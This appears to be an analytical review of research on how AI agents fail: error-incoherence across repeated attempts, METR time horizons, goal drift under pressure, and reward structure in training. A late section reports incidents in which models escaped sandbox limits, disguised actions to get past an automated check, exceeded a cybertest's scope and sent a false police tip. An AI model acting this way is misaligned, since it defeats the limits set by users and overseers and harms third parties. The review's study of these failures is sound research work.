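The second model makes a tenth as many errors as the first, but a larger share of its error comes from variance, so it scores higher. The third model scores almost as high, although it makes the same mistake every time it is wrong. A model that guesses at random scores only 0.50. The score on a single question therefore depends heavily on how often the model is right.

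Error-incoherence is more informative over many questions. Suppose two models are each right 97% of the time. One always gives the same wrong answers to the same 3% of questions, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 3% chance of getting any given question wrong, so it scores about 0.98. Asking again would help with the second model's errors but not the first's.

For coding tasks, this interpretation is exact. If a unit test passes in a fraction p of runs, its squared bias is (1 – p)², its variance is p(1 – p), and its error-incoherence is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a new run would pass a test that an earlier run failed. If one test passes 90% of the time and another never passes, error-incoherence is 0.09 / 1.10, or about 0.08, because nearly all the failures come from the test that never passes.

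### The models and tasks

Hägele and colleagues did the work in summer 2025 through a fellowship program at Anthropic. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on four kinds of task:

- Multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and from MMLU. They sampled each question 30 times, using ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and three attempts with each.
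- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Each model attempted the whole set 30 times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per task.
- Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training goals, again with 30 answers to each.
- An artificial optimization problem, for which they trained small models of their own.

Because the example questions changed, variance on the multiple-choice tasks includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. For the main results, the researchers also had the company models give a probability for each option instead of picking one. A model that was unsure but consistent, answering 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% every time, would then have the bias in the table's first row but no variance. The main multiple-choice results use a version of the formula that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error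 does, but squared error gave similar patterns.

Thirty samples per question seem to be enough to estimate averages over a whole set of questions. In a test with 100 samples per question from o3-mini, these averages stabilized after about 30 samples, but the estimates for individual questions had not stabilized by then.

### Longer attempts fail less consistently

The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of an attempt, measured in reasoning tokens on the multiple-choice questions, actions on the coding tasks and steps in the optimization problem. The evidence from the multiple-choice safety questions is weaker, because the published charts leave out sets of questions that showed no noticeable trend.

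The finding that variance makes up a larger share of error on harder tasks could easily have gone the other way, because a model can also fail a hard task every time, which counts as bias. For a single unit test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so making the test harder lowers it. One commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* nevertheless called the finding trivially obvious, arguing that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that there is no reason for consistent misbehavior to increase as well, so the share of error from variance must rise.

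Still, attempts tend to be longer on harder questions. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question by whether they used more or less reasoning than that question's median. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. Splitting coding attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

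According to a second LessWrong critique, even this comparison doesn't establish the conclusion. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. Short attempts would then agree and long ones would differ because of how the question is designed, whichever model was answering. The critique accepts that longer attempts agree less, but denies that this correlation is evidence about the models.

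This objection to the claim that long reasoning makes a model less consistent is fair. It matters less for predicting failures, because a user who sees a long attempt would still have reason to expect the next one to differ.

The study also tested the effect of thinking longer more directly, by varying the reasoning budget, a user setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So the large increase in error-incoherence appears when a model happens to think longer than usual on a question, and mostly disappears when the longer thinking comes from a larger budget. A natural explanation is that being stuck makes models both think longer and err less consistently. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because the models backtrack and correct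 themselves more, but they couldn't check this because AI companies don't publish how the budgets work.

Averaging several answers reduces variance more reliably. The researchers drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. In the first row of the table above, averaging groups of four would reduce variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. Groups of 16 would reduce error-incoherence to 0.20. Averaging is less useful outside question-answering, because an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file, with other attempts.

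The measure also doesn't show why attempts differ. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another response on LessWrong, lists three possible causes: the model loses track of something important it read earlier, never looks for information it needs, or has badly calibrated values. It proposes repeating the failed attempts with the relevant information inserted just before the decision, then with a prompt or tool for requesting more information. It would attribute failures that persist after both changes to values. The post predicts that losing track of earlier information accounts for most of the effect in long attempts, but it reports no results.

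### Larger models

The relationship with model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions but higher on the hardest group. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions.

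The fall on easy questions may partly reflect wrong answer keys, since the calculation assumes every key is correct. If a few are wrong, a strong model that always answers those questions correctly is scored as consistently mistaken, and those questions make up more of its measured error as it makes fewer real mistakes.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the "Hot Mess" abstract emphasized settings in which larger models were less consistent, when the results were mixed and leaned toward larger models being more consistent. For Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest. The critic thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise. The critic had first claimed that consistency improved with size in almost every experiment, but withdrew this when another commenter pointed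 to counterexamples.

A co-author of the study replied that two of the three kinds of evidence on size, the 2023 survey and the optimization experiment, did show error-incoherence rising with capability. Neither adds much, and the survey's opinions about coherence can't establish how much of a language model's error varies between attempts.

In the optimization experiment, the researchers trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. They generated 20,000 example paths and trained the networks to predict each next step. Then they had each network make 2,048 moves from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, the networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers infer that models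 learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

The critic replied that the small networks failed because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different target, so their bias has little to do with misaligned goals. David Johnston, a commenter who partly defended the paper, thought the experiment was still some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimizers. But every training example showed an algorithm moving toward the right target, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a wrong one. The networks also always chose the most probable next token, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical, and "variance" here means the spread of results across different starting points. The experiment therefore has little bearing on whether repeated attempts at one task fail in the same way, and even less on reinforcement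 learning, in which a model has to find successful steps for itself.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, and a language model producing text is one. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen system has zero probability of being one. According to the critique, this argument proves too much, because systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, and language models do both. Companies train their systems rather than choosing them at random, and they are trying hard to produce ones that solve difficult problems over long periods.

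The author who replied accepted the comparison with grammar and said it illustrated the point that nearly every useful property takes work to produce. The author added that companies work to reduce total error without specifically trying to control how it divides into bias and variance. This is a better argument than the one about measure zero, but it gives no reason to expect either bias or variance to outlast the other.

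### How much error remains

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down.

The critic's main objection is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the variance or the bias is. The critic imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is close to 1, but it hardly ever fails, and the critic asks why this should reassure us that the model won't pursue goals contrary to our interests. The author replied that we would be much better off with this model, because if it did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would at least differ between copies and over time.

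The measure supports only part of that reply. It compares the outcomes of separate attempts, so it can show that copies of a model are unlikely to converge on the same wrong result, but not what happens within one attempt. An agent could pick a different bad goal at the start of each run and then work toward it skillfully for a week. Its error-incoherence would be high, and every run would be dangerous. Johnston considered a similar agent and thought it would be unstable, because an agent so weakly committed to its goal would probably lose it from one day to the next. That seems plausible for long projects, but less so for a task that takes an hour.

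In the discussion under the critique, one author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The author added that the study hadn't measured how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with each other. The team then changed the term to "error-incoherence" in the paper and its blog post, although the conference version of the abstract still uses "incoherence". An author also apologized that the blog post had been hasty and in parts sloppy. The revised post describes an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures.

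Johnston gave what is probably the best defense of the link between consistent failures and goals. If a model became very capable before its goals were right, we would expect it to fail consistently, because an agent that knows the best way to reach its goal has little reason to vary what it does. Mostly inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a model is not like this. Johnston called this evidence extremely weak, and it is weaker still for an agent that hides its goal. One author argued that a deceptive agent would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about a result we don't want. But it would do so only once it stopped behaving well. During testing, its only failures might be unintended mistakes, which could be as inconsistent as any other agent's.

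Low relative coherence also doesn't make a powerful agent safe. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* illustrated this with amoebas who reassure themselves that humans are too disorganized to be a threat. Another commenter argued that companies select for intelligence and coherence together, because a clever but disorganized AI will lose to better organized ones in the marketplace and perhaps during training. If so, we should expect training to remove at least the kinds of inconsistency that lower reward.

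The authors' own caveat is especially relevant to outcome-based reinforcement learning. They divide bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias_mesa + Bias_spec

Bias_mesa is the model's average departure from the objective it was trained on, and Bias_spec is that objective's departure from what the designers intended. The researchers think Bias_spec was negligible in their tasks. But they worry that it will come to dominate where designers specify the objective badly, because greater capability reduces variance and Bias_mesa but not Bias_spec. A well-trained agent might therefore exploit the same flaw in its grader on every attempt. The study wouldn't have detected this on the coding tasks, because it counted any run that passed the unit tests as error-free, even one that used an unintended shortcut.

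### What outcome-based training might change

None of these experiments varied the amount of reinforcement learning. All the company models had some reinforcement learning, but they also differ in size, data and design. The nearest comparison in the paper is between Qwen3's pretrained models, versions trained to follow instructions, and versions that think before answering. Accuracy improved faster with model size in the thinking versions, and Hägele and colleagues suggest that scaling up reinforcement learning multiplies the benefit of a larger model, but they compared the versions only on accuracy. The thinking versions also produced text before answering, while the researchers scored the other versions from the probabilities those models gave to each option.

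Group relative policy optimization learns only from problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others. These problems contribute the variance between attempts, so we have some reason to expect that the direct effect of training is to remove inconsistent failures and leave consistent ones.

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and never solves another. Its error-incoherence is 0.25 / 1.50, or 0.17. If training raises the first pass rate to 90%, error-incoherence falls to 0.09 / 1.10, or 0.08. The failures have become more alike, but the model hasn't acquired a wrong goal, and it still fails the second problem for whatever reason it did before. Now suppose that what it learned also helps with the second problem, which it begins to solve 30% of the time. Error-incoherence rises to 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.38, even though the model has improved at both problems. Anyone who measures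 error-incoherence across checkpoints would therefore need to report bias and variance separately for each problem, because a fall in the ratio alone would fit the heuristic-policy account as well as the maximizer account.

Some evidence suggests that training makes attempts more alike. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an experiment on 30 maths problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt had risen by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen from 66.7% to 63.3%. That fall is a difference of one problem, from 20 to 19, although the report calls its result decisive.

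Other studies report similar results. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) cites several that found higher accuracy on single attempts and a narrower range of answers after this kind of training. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), standard group-based training reduced three measures of diversity on all six sets of maths problems. One measure fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on the easiest set, school word problems, and from 0.48 to 0.44 on olympiad problems. These measures describe how varied the attempts are, not how varied the failures are. They don't show whether error-incoherence rose or fell, because a model that has settled on one method may still make a mistake at a different step each time.

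*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* draws a related distinction between never starting a workable approach and starting one but failing to carry it out. Never starting one should usually produce the same failure on each attempt, while failing to carry one out should usually produce varied failures. If training stops a model from trying some approaches and improves how it carries out the rest, bias would account for more of its error on problems that need the approaches it no longer tries.

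*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a different score for repeated runs of agents. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of runs, its outcome consistency is (2p – 1)², averaged over tasks. This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. When an agent improves from 70% to 97% on a task, its outcome consistency rises from 0.16 to 0.88, while its error-incoherence in the four-option example also rises, from 0.80 to 0.98. Both scores describe the same improvement, in which the agent's results become more predictable and its few remaining failures are ones that a retry would probably fix.

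Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over two years, on two sets of tasks. Their measure of reliability combined consistency, robustness to small changes, and how well the models predicted their own failures. Reliability improved only slightly as accuracy rose, and they single out consistency as one of the two areas most in need of work. Companies greatly increased reinforcement learning during those years, so if it strongly favored agents that behave the same way every time, we might have expected a larger improvement. But the models differed in many other respects, and an agent can reach the same goal by a different route on each run. Part of the consistency score penalizes this by comparing the actions that agents took and the resources they used.

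## Keeping to a goal through a long task

Judging an agent's persistence requires checking whether it keeps to a goal within a single attempt, rather than comparing its attempts. Persistence is also different from success. An agent that spots a bug in the first file it opens didn't need to persist, and one that spends two days trying to prove a false theorem was persistent even though it failed.

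Persistence also differs from remembering instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a website without touching the customer database. Ten hours later, the agent may still be working on speed but have lost track of the restriction, and it could then do more harm than if it had given up.

Persistence also doesn't show that an agent has a goal of its own. The agent might be doing what its user asked, following instructions in a document it read during the task, trying to get a high score, or pursuing something nobody asked for. We can tell these goals apart only when they call for different actions.

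### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a task agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which goes roughly like this:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task. The length of the task is usually the average time (a geometric mean) of the people who succeeded.
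2. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens.
3. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, and METR rescores attempts where necessary.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days, about 4.3 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's earlier tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

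The 27 hours is how long a person would need, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent that is five times faster would have to stay on course for only about five and a half hours.

METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on one another. It would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A longer time horizon is therefore some evidence that agents can carry a goal through many dependent steps. But an agent could also have a longer horizon because it knows more at the start or makes fewer mistakes, even if it responds to setbacks exactly as before. And since METR sets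 the goal of every task, the horizon doesn't measure whether agents have goals of their own.

Some doublings of task length are also harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30 were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

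The results also come mostly from software work that a program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the November update's tests of judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress mainly in programming and maths, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. These differences may reflect skill rather than persistence, but we can't assume that an agent with a 27-hour horizon in software would keep going as well in other work.

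Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even in research and software, the horizon is far shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam compared estimates based on METR's tasks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the METR-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam extrapolated the METR figures from a different index of capability, which gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. In November, METR itself measured a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap is therefore probably smaller than Naam estimates, though it could still be large.

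### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of METR's earlier results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate is then

S(t) = 2^(–t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so h is a half-life. With a horizon of 27 hours, the agent completes half of all 27-hour tasks and a quarter of all 54-hour tasks. We can also work out the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time:

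t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 27 × 0.322 = 8.7 hours.

For 99% success, the task could take a person only about 23 minutes.

In this model, a long task is a series of steps, and failing any of them can end the attempt. If a 27-hour task has 27 one-hour steps and the agent gets through each one 97.5% of the time, it will finish about half its attempts. An agent 20 hours into the task is no more likely to get through the next hour than one that has just started.

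In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. We can write this curve as

S(t) = 2^(–(t/h)^κ).

If κ is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If κ is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for humans. For a 27-hour horizon, these values make a large difference:

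| κ | Task length at 80% success | Success on a 54-hour task | Success on a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 8.7 hours | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical of models, according to Ord) | 4.1 hours | 35% | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 1.3 hours | 41% | 20% |

So 8.7 hours is probably too high an estimate for 80% success, while the original formula underestimates success on very long tasks. Hamilton's curve may not be right either, since METR's S-shaped curve fits about equally well, and each fits better for seven models. The two curves differ most at high reliability, where Ord calculates that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton last updated the analysis in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the harder tasks METR added in November.

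The value of κ could be evidence about persistence. Hamilton suggests that humans have a lower κ than models because they are better at correcting their errors as they go. As models improved, their overall rate of failure fell by orders of magnitude, but κ showed no clear trend. If more reinforcement learning had been teaching models to recover from setbacks as people do, κ might have fallen toward the human value. Ord expected a low κ for Claude Opus 4.5 because its success rates seemed to imply one, and was puzzled when the estimate was similar to those for other models. Both Hamilton and Ord warn that there isn't much data for any one model.

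A more basic problem with reading κ this way is that METR compares tasks of different lengths, and the fitted curves don't use information about when during an attempt an agent went wrong. A falling failure rate could therefore come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose that on half of all tasks an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and on the other half it never fails. Its average success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour tasks and 56% on three-hour tasks. It looks as if 75% of attempts survive the first hour, 83% of those survive the second and 90% of those survive the third. The failure rate appears to fall because a growing share of the surviving attempts are at tasks the agent never fails, even though the agent doesn't become more reliable during any task.

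METR's results suggest that this kind of mixing is common. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5's success therefore depended heavily on the task, and much less on whether it happened to lose track of its goal during an attempt. Losing track may matter more on longer tasks, since Hägele and colleagues found that failures vary more between longer attempts.

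### Pressure to change goals

A more direct way to test persistence is to give an agent a goal and then tempt it to pursue another. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues did this with a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent read news, emails and prices, then bought and sold stocks. The researchers had sorted the stocks into two groups, one that served the agent's goal and one that served the competing goal.

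The agent faced two kinds of pressure. In one experiment, news stories and emails pushed it toward the competing goal for 30 quarters, without directly telling it to change its goal. In the other, the agent had instructions to pursue the competing goal first, as a temporary step toward its real one. This phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the agent then had to notice that the phase was over and switch to its real goal. Some runs combined both kinds of pressure.

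The main score for goal drift is

GD = φ_b – φ_e,

where φ_b is the share of the available money that the agent invested in line with its goal without any pressure, and φ_e is the share it invested that way under pressure. If pressure reduced the share from 90% to 65%, the score would be 0.25. A second score measures whether the agent failed to sell stocks left over from the temporary phase. The researchers averaged each score over 20 pairs of runs. They counted any change toward the assigned goal as zero, so chance differences between runs can only raise the average, and very small scores may not mean much.

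The agents tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, news and emails caused a lot of drift. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make money. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most when the goal was to make money. Adding a sentence that began "Remember: your one and only goal" and telling the agent to ignore the other consideration nearly eliminated the drift.

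The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which AI companies train models to have. For example, an email might argue that higher profits would help pension funds. So an agent that changed its investments may have been persistently trying to help the people it worked for. It drifted from the goal in its instructions toward what the fund's stakeholders wanted, not toward a goal of its own.

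Switching back after a temporary phase was harder, even with the stronger instructions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a positive score for its purchases in 240 runs, including those with temporary phases of roughly 90,000 tokens. The paper describes its adherence as nearly perfect over more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, which is accurate for its purchases but not its sales. After the longest phase under combined pressure, Claude scored 0.72 for failing to sell the old stocks. All the models were generally better at stopping purchases of the wrong stocks than at selling the ones they had.

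The researchers asked the agents to state their goals at the end of each run, and the answers broadly matched the agents' behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. After a temporary phase without other pressure, agents that misstated their goal nearly always gave a mix of the two goals rather than the competing goal alone.

The researchers then tried to find the cause:

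- They replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so the distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause.
- They kept the agent's stocks but erased its record of the temporary phase. Drift no longer increased with the length of that phase, so a more complicated portfolio wasn't the cause either.
- They replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text. The more of these replies there were, the more the agent drifted, apparently because it copied the pattern.
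- They had GPT-4o mini continue from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record and vice versa. GPT-4o mini drifted less than usual and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more, though most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly because they imitate their own earlier actions. They consider the random-text experiment only suggestive, but the explanation also fits the difference between the two kinds of pressure. An agent that only has to resist emails can keep to its goal by repeating its earlier trades, whereas one that has to switch back must stop repeating them. Some apparent persistence may therefore come from the same habit of repetition that would cause drift when an agent has to switch back, which supports the heuristic-policy account.

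None of these four models is a reasoning model, so the results can't show what large amounts of outcome-based reinforcement learning do. On tasks that require a change of approach, such training should penalize an agent for copying its earlier mistakes, since those attempts would usually fail. Running the fund simulation on checkpoints from one training run would test this.

### When persistent agents meet restrictions

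By 2026, AI companies were reporting agents that persisted too much. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods and had already been used to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. When earlier models ran into the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

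In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to share its results only in the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results publicly.

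The goal of making a public submission came from the contest's instructions, so the model was neither doing what its user wanted nor pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI says that earlier models were less persistent, failed to find a way out and gave up on the submission. That suggests they too had taken up the contest's goal, and that the new model differed in how long it kept trying and how good it was at finding weaknesses. We can't separate these two differences using OpenAI's account.

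In another case, a user asked the model to solve a problem, and the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that weren't public. It tried to retrieve them from the system that graded the submissions. When an automated check blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing to get past the check. It explained this openly to the user and in its reasoning.

The model was presumably trying to produce a successful solution, which is what the user had asked for in a narrow sense. But someone who wants a problem solved doesn't usually want a copy of another system's answer. A model that sought only a high score would have tried to copy the answer, and so would one that took the request too literally. The model's openness is some evidence that it wasn't hiding a goal from the user, though a score-seeking model would have had no reason to hide the attempt unless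 it expected to lose credit.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After OpenAI trained the new model to remember them, the model stayed within them for longer. This is good evidence that persistence and memory for instructions are separate abilities, because the model could keep pursuing a task while losing track of the task's limits. But forgetting doesn't explain the case of the automated check, since the model wrote that it was trying to get around the check.

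OpenAI stopped using the model internally, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. Checking actions one at a time hadn't been enough, because each step could look acceptable even when the result was something the user would never have approved. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught many more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

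This is some of the clearest evidence that a model designed for long tasks can be more persistent than earlier ones. But it comes from a few incidents, and OpenAI doesn't describe the model's training in enough detail to show which part of the training made it more persistent. The tests also don't compare checkpoints from the same training run.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behavior. In most of the incidents, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic sorted them into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and getting around the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world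 impact minimal and the incidents much less severe than others it had reported in July and September.

The simplest explanation for why Claude got around limits on data or web pages is that it was trying to get information for a task someone had given it. If so, the goal came from the user or tester, and the problem was that Claude bypassed those limits to achieve it.

According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a local police department's website to say that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching a description. It left the name and contact fields blank. The tip was false, and it is hard to see how sending it would have served anyone's goal. A habit of filling in and submitting forms would explain the action at least as well as a plan would, which is another reason not to treat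 every unwanted action as evidence of persistence.

A cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of how often an agent goes too far in pursuing a goal it was given. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. In the other 34 runs it stayed within the scope, so being given a goal didn't always lead it to disregard the limits.

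Anthropic had drawn a similar distinction in April, in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It said it didn't believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Developers can try to correct this behavior by training models to respect limits, as OpenAI did, without having to remove a hidden goal. But if a model's single goal were to score well on whatever task it had, we would also expect it to pursue assigned tasks strongly, so these incidents can't rule out such a goal.

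Evidence that an agent had a goal of its own would include behavior that the user's task doesn't explain. On its alignment blog, Anthropic describes examples of this, in which models acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. But a model that protects another model in one scenario might only be following a habit that the scenario triggered.

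## Whether longer training episodes make goals reach further ahead

An agent can work on a task for days without basing its choices on anything that happens after the task ends. Training can directly teach an agent to look further ahead only by rewarding it for later outcomes, so we need to know which outcomes the reward covers.

### What the reward covers

Standard reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens each action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

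G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The sum stops at the end of the episode. A later reward of 1 therefore adds these amounts to an action's return:

| When the reward arrives | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps later | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
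| 100 steps later | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 500 steps later | 0.0066 | 0.61 | 1 |
| After the episode has ended | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a coding agent can make a quick fix that earns 0.1 at once, or start a rewrite that earns 1 after 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewrite is worth only 0.0066, so training favors the quick fix, but it favors the rewrite if the discount factor is 1. If the episode ends after 400 steps, the rewrite earns nothing, so training favors the quick fix at any discount factor.

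For language-model agents, the discount factor is often effectively 1, because group relative policy optimization gives every token in an attempt the same credit for the final result. Training on longer episodes therefore rewards patience up to the new end. It does not determine how the agent would act for the sake of anything later, unless caring about later outcomes changes its score before the end.

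The agent also partly controls when an episode ends. The 2026 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that a response ends when the model produces a stop token, so its length depends on the policy. Some training methods penalize long responses, which rewards finishing early even when the discount factor is 1.

### Where an episode ends

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit seems natural, such as one game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions. If a training run lasts six months, the incentivized episode can't be longer than that, but it could be much shorter.

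In current agent training, the incentivized episode often differs from what looks like an episode. A long task can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so the harness summarizes the work and continues in a fresh context. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes a method that scores only the last context, which contains the answer, and gives all the earlier ones the same credit. In *QwenGyre* (2026), one reward covers a whole task, even if the agent reset its context or handed parts of the work to other agents. The incentivized episode then includes all of this work, although each context might look like a separate episode.

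Some training methods also reward effects that their designers meant to exclude. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had simple agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. An agent would average 0 per round if it always cooperated and –0.5 if it always defected. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, making each round its own episode, so the agents should have learned to defect.

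They did so under a plain policy-gradient method, the same family as group relative policy optimization. But agents often learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Cooperative learners scored better over time, so this selection favored them. Agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Cooperative rounds tended to follow other cooperative rounds, which made cooperating look more valuable than it was.

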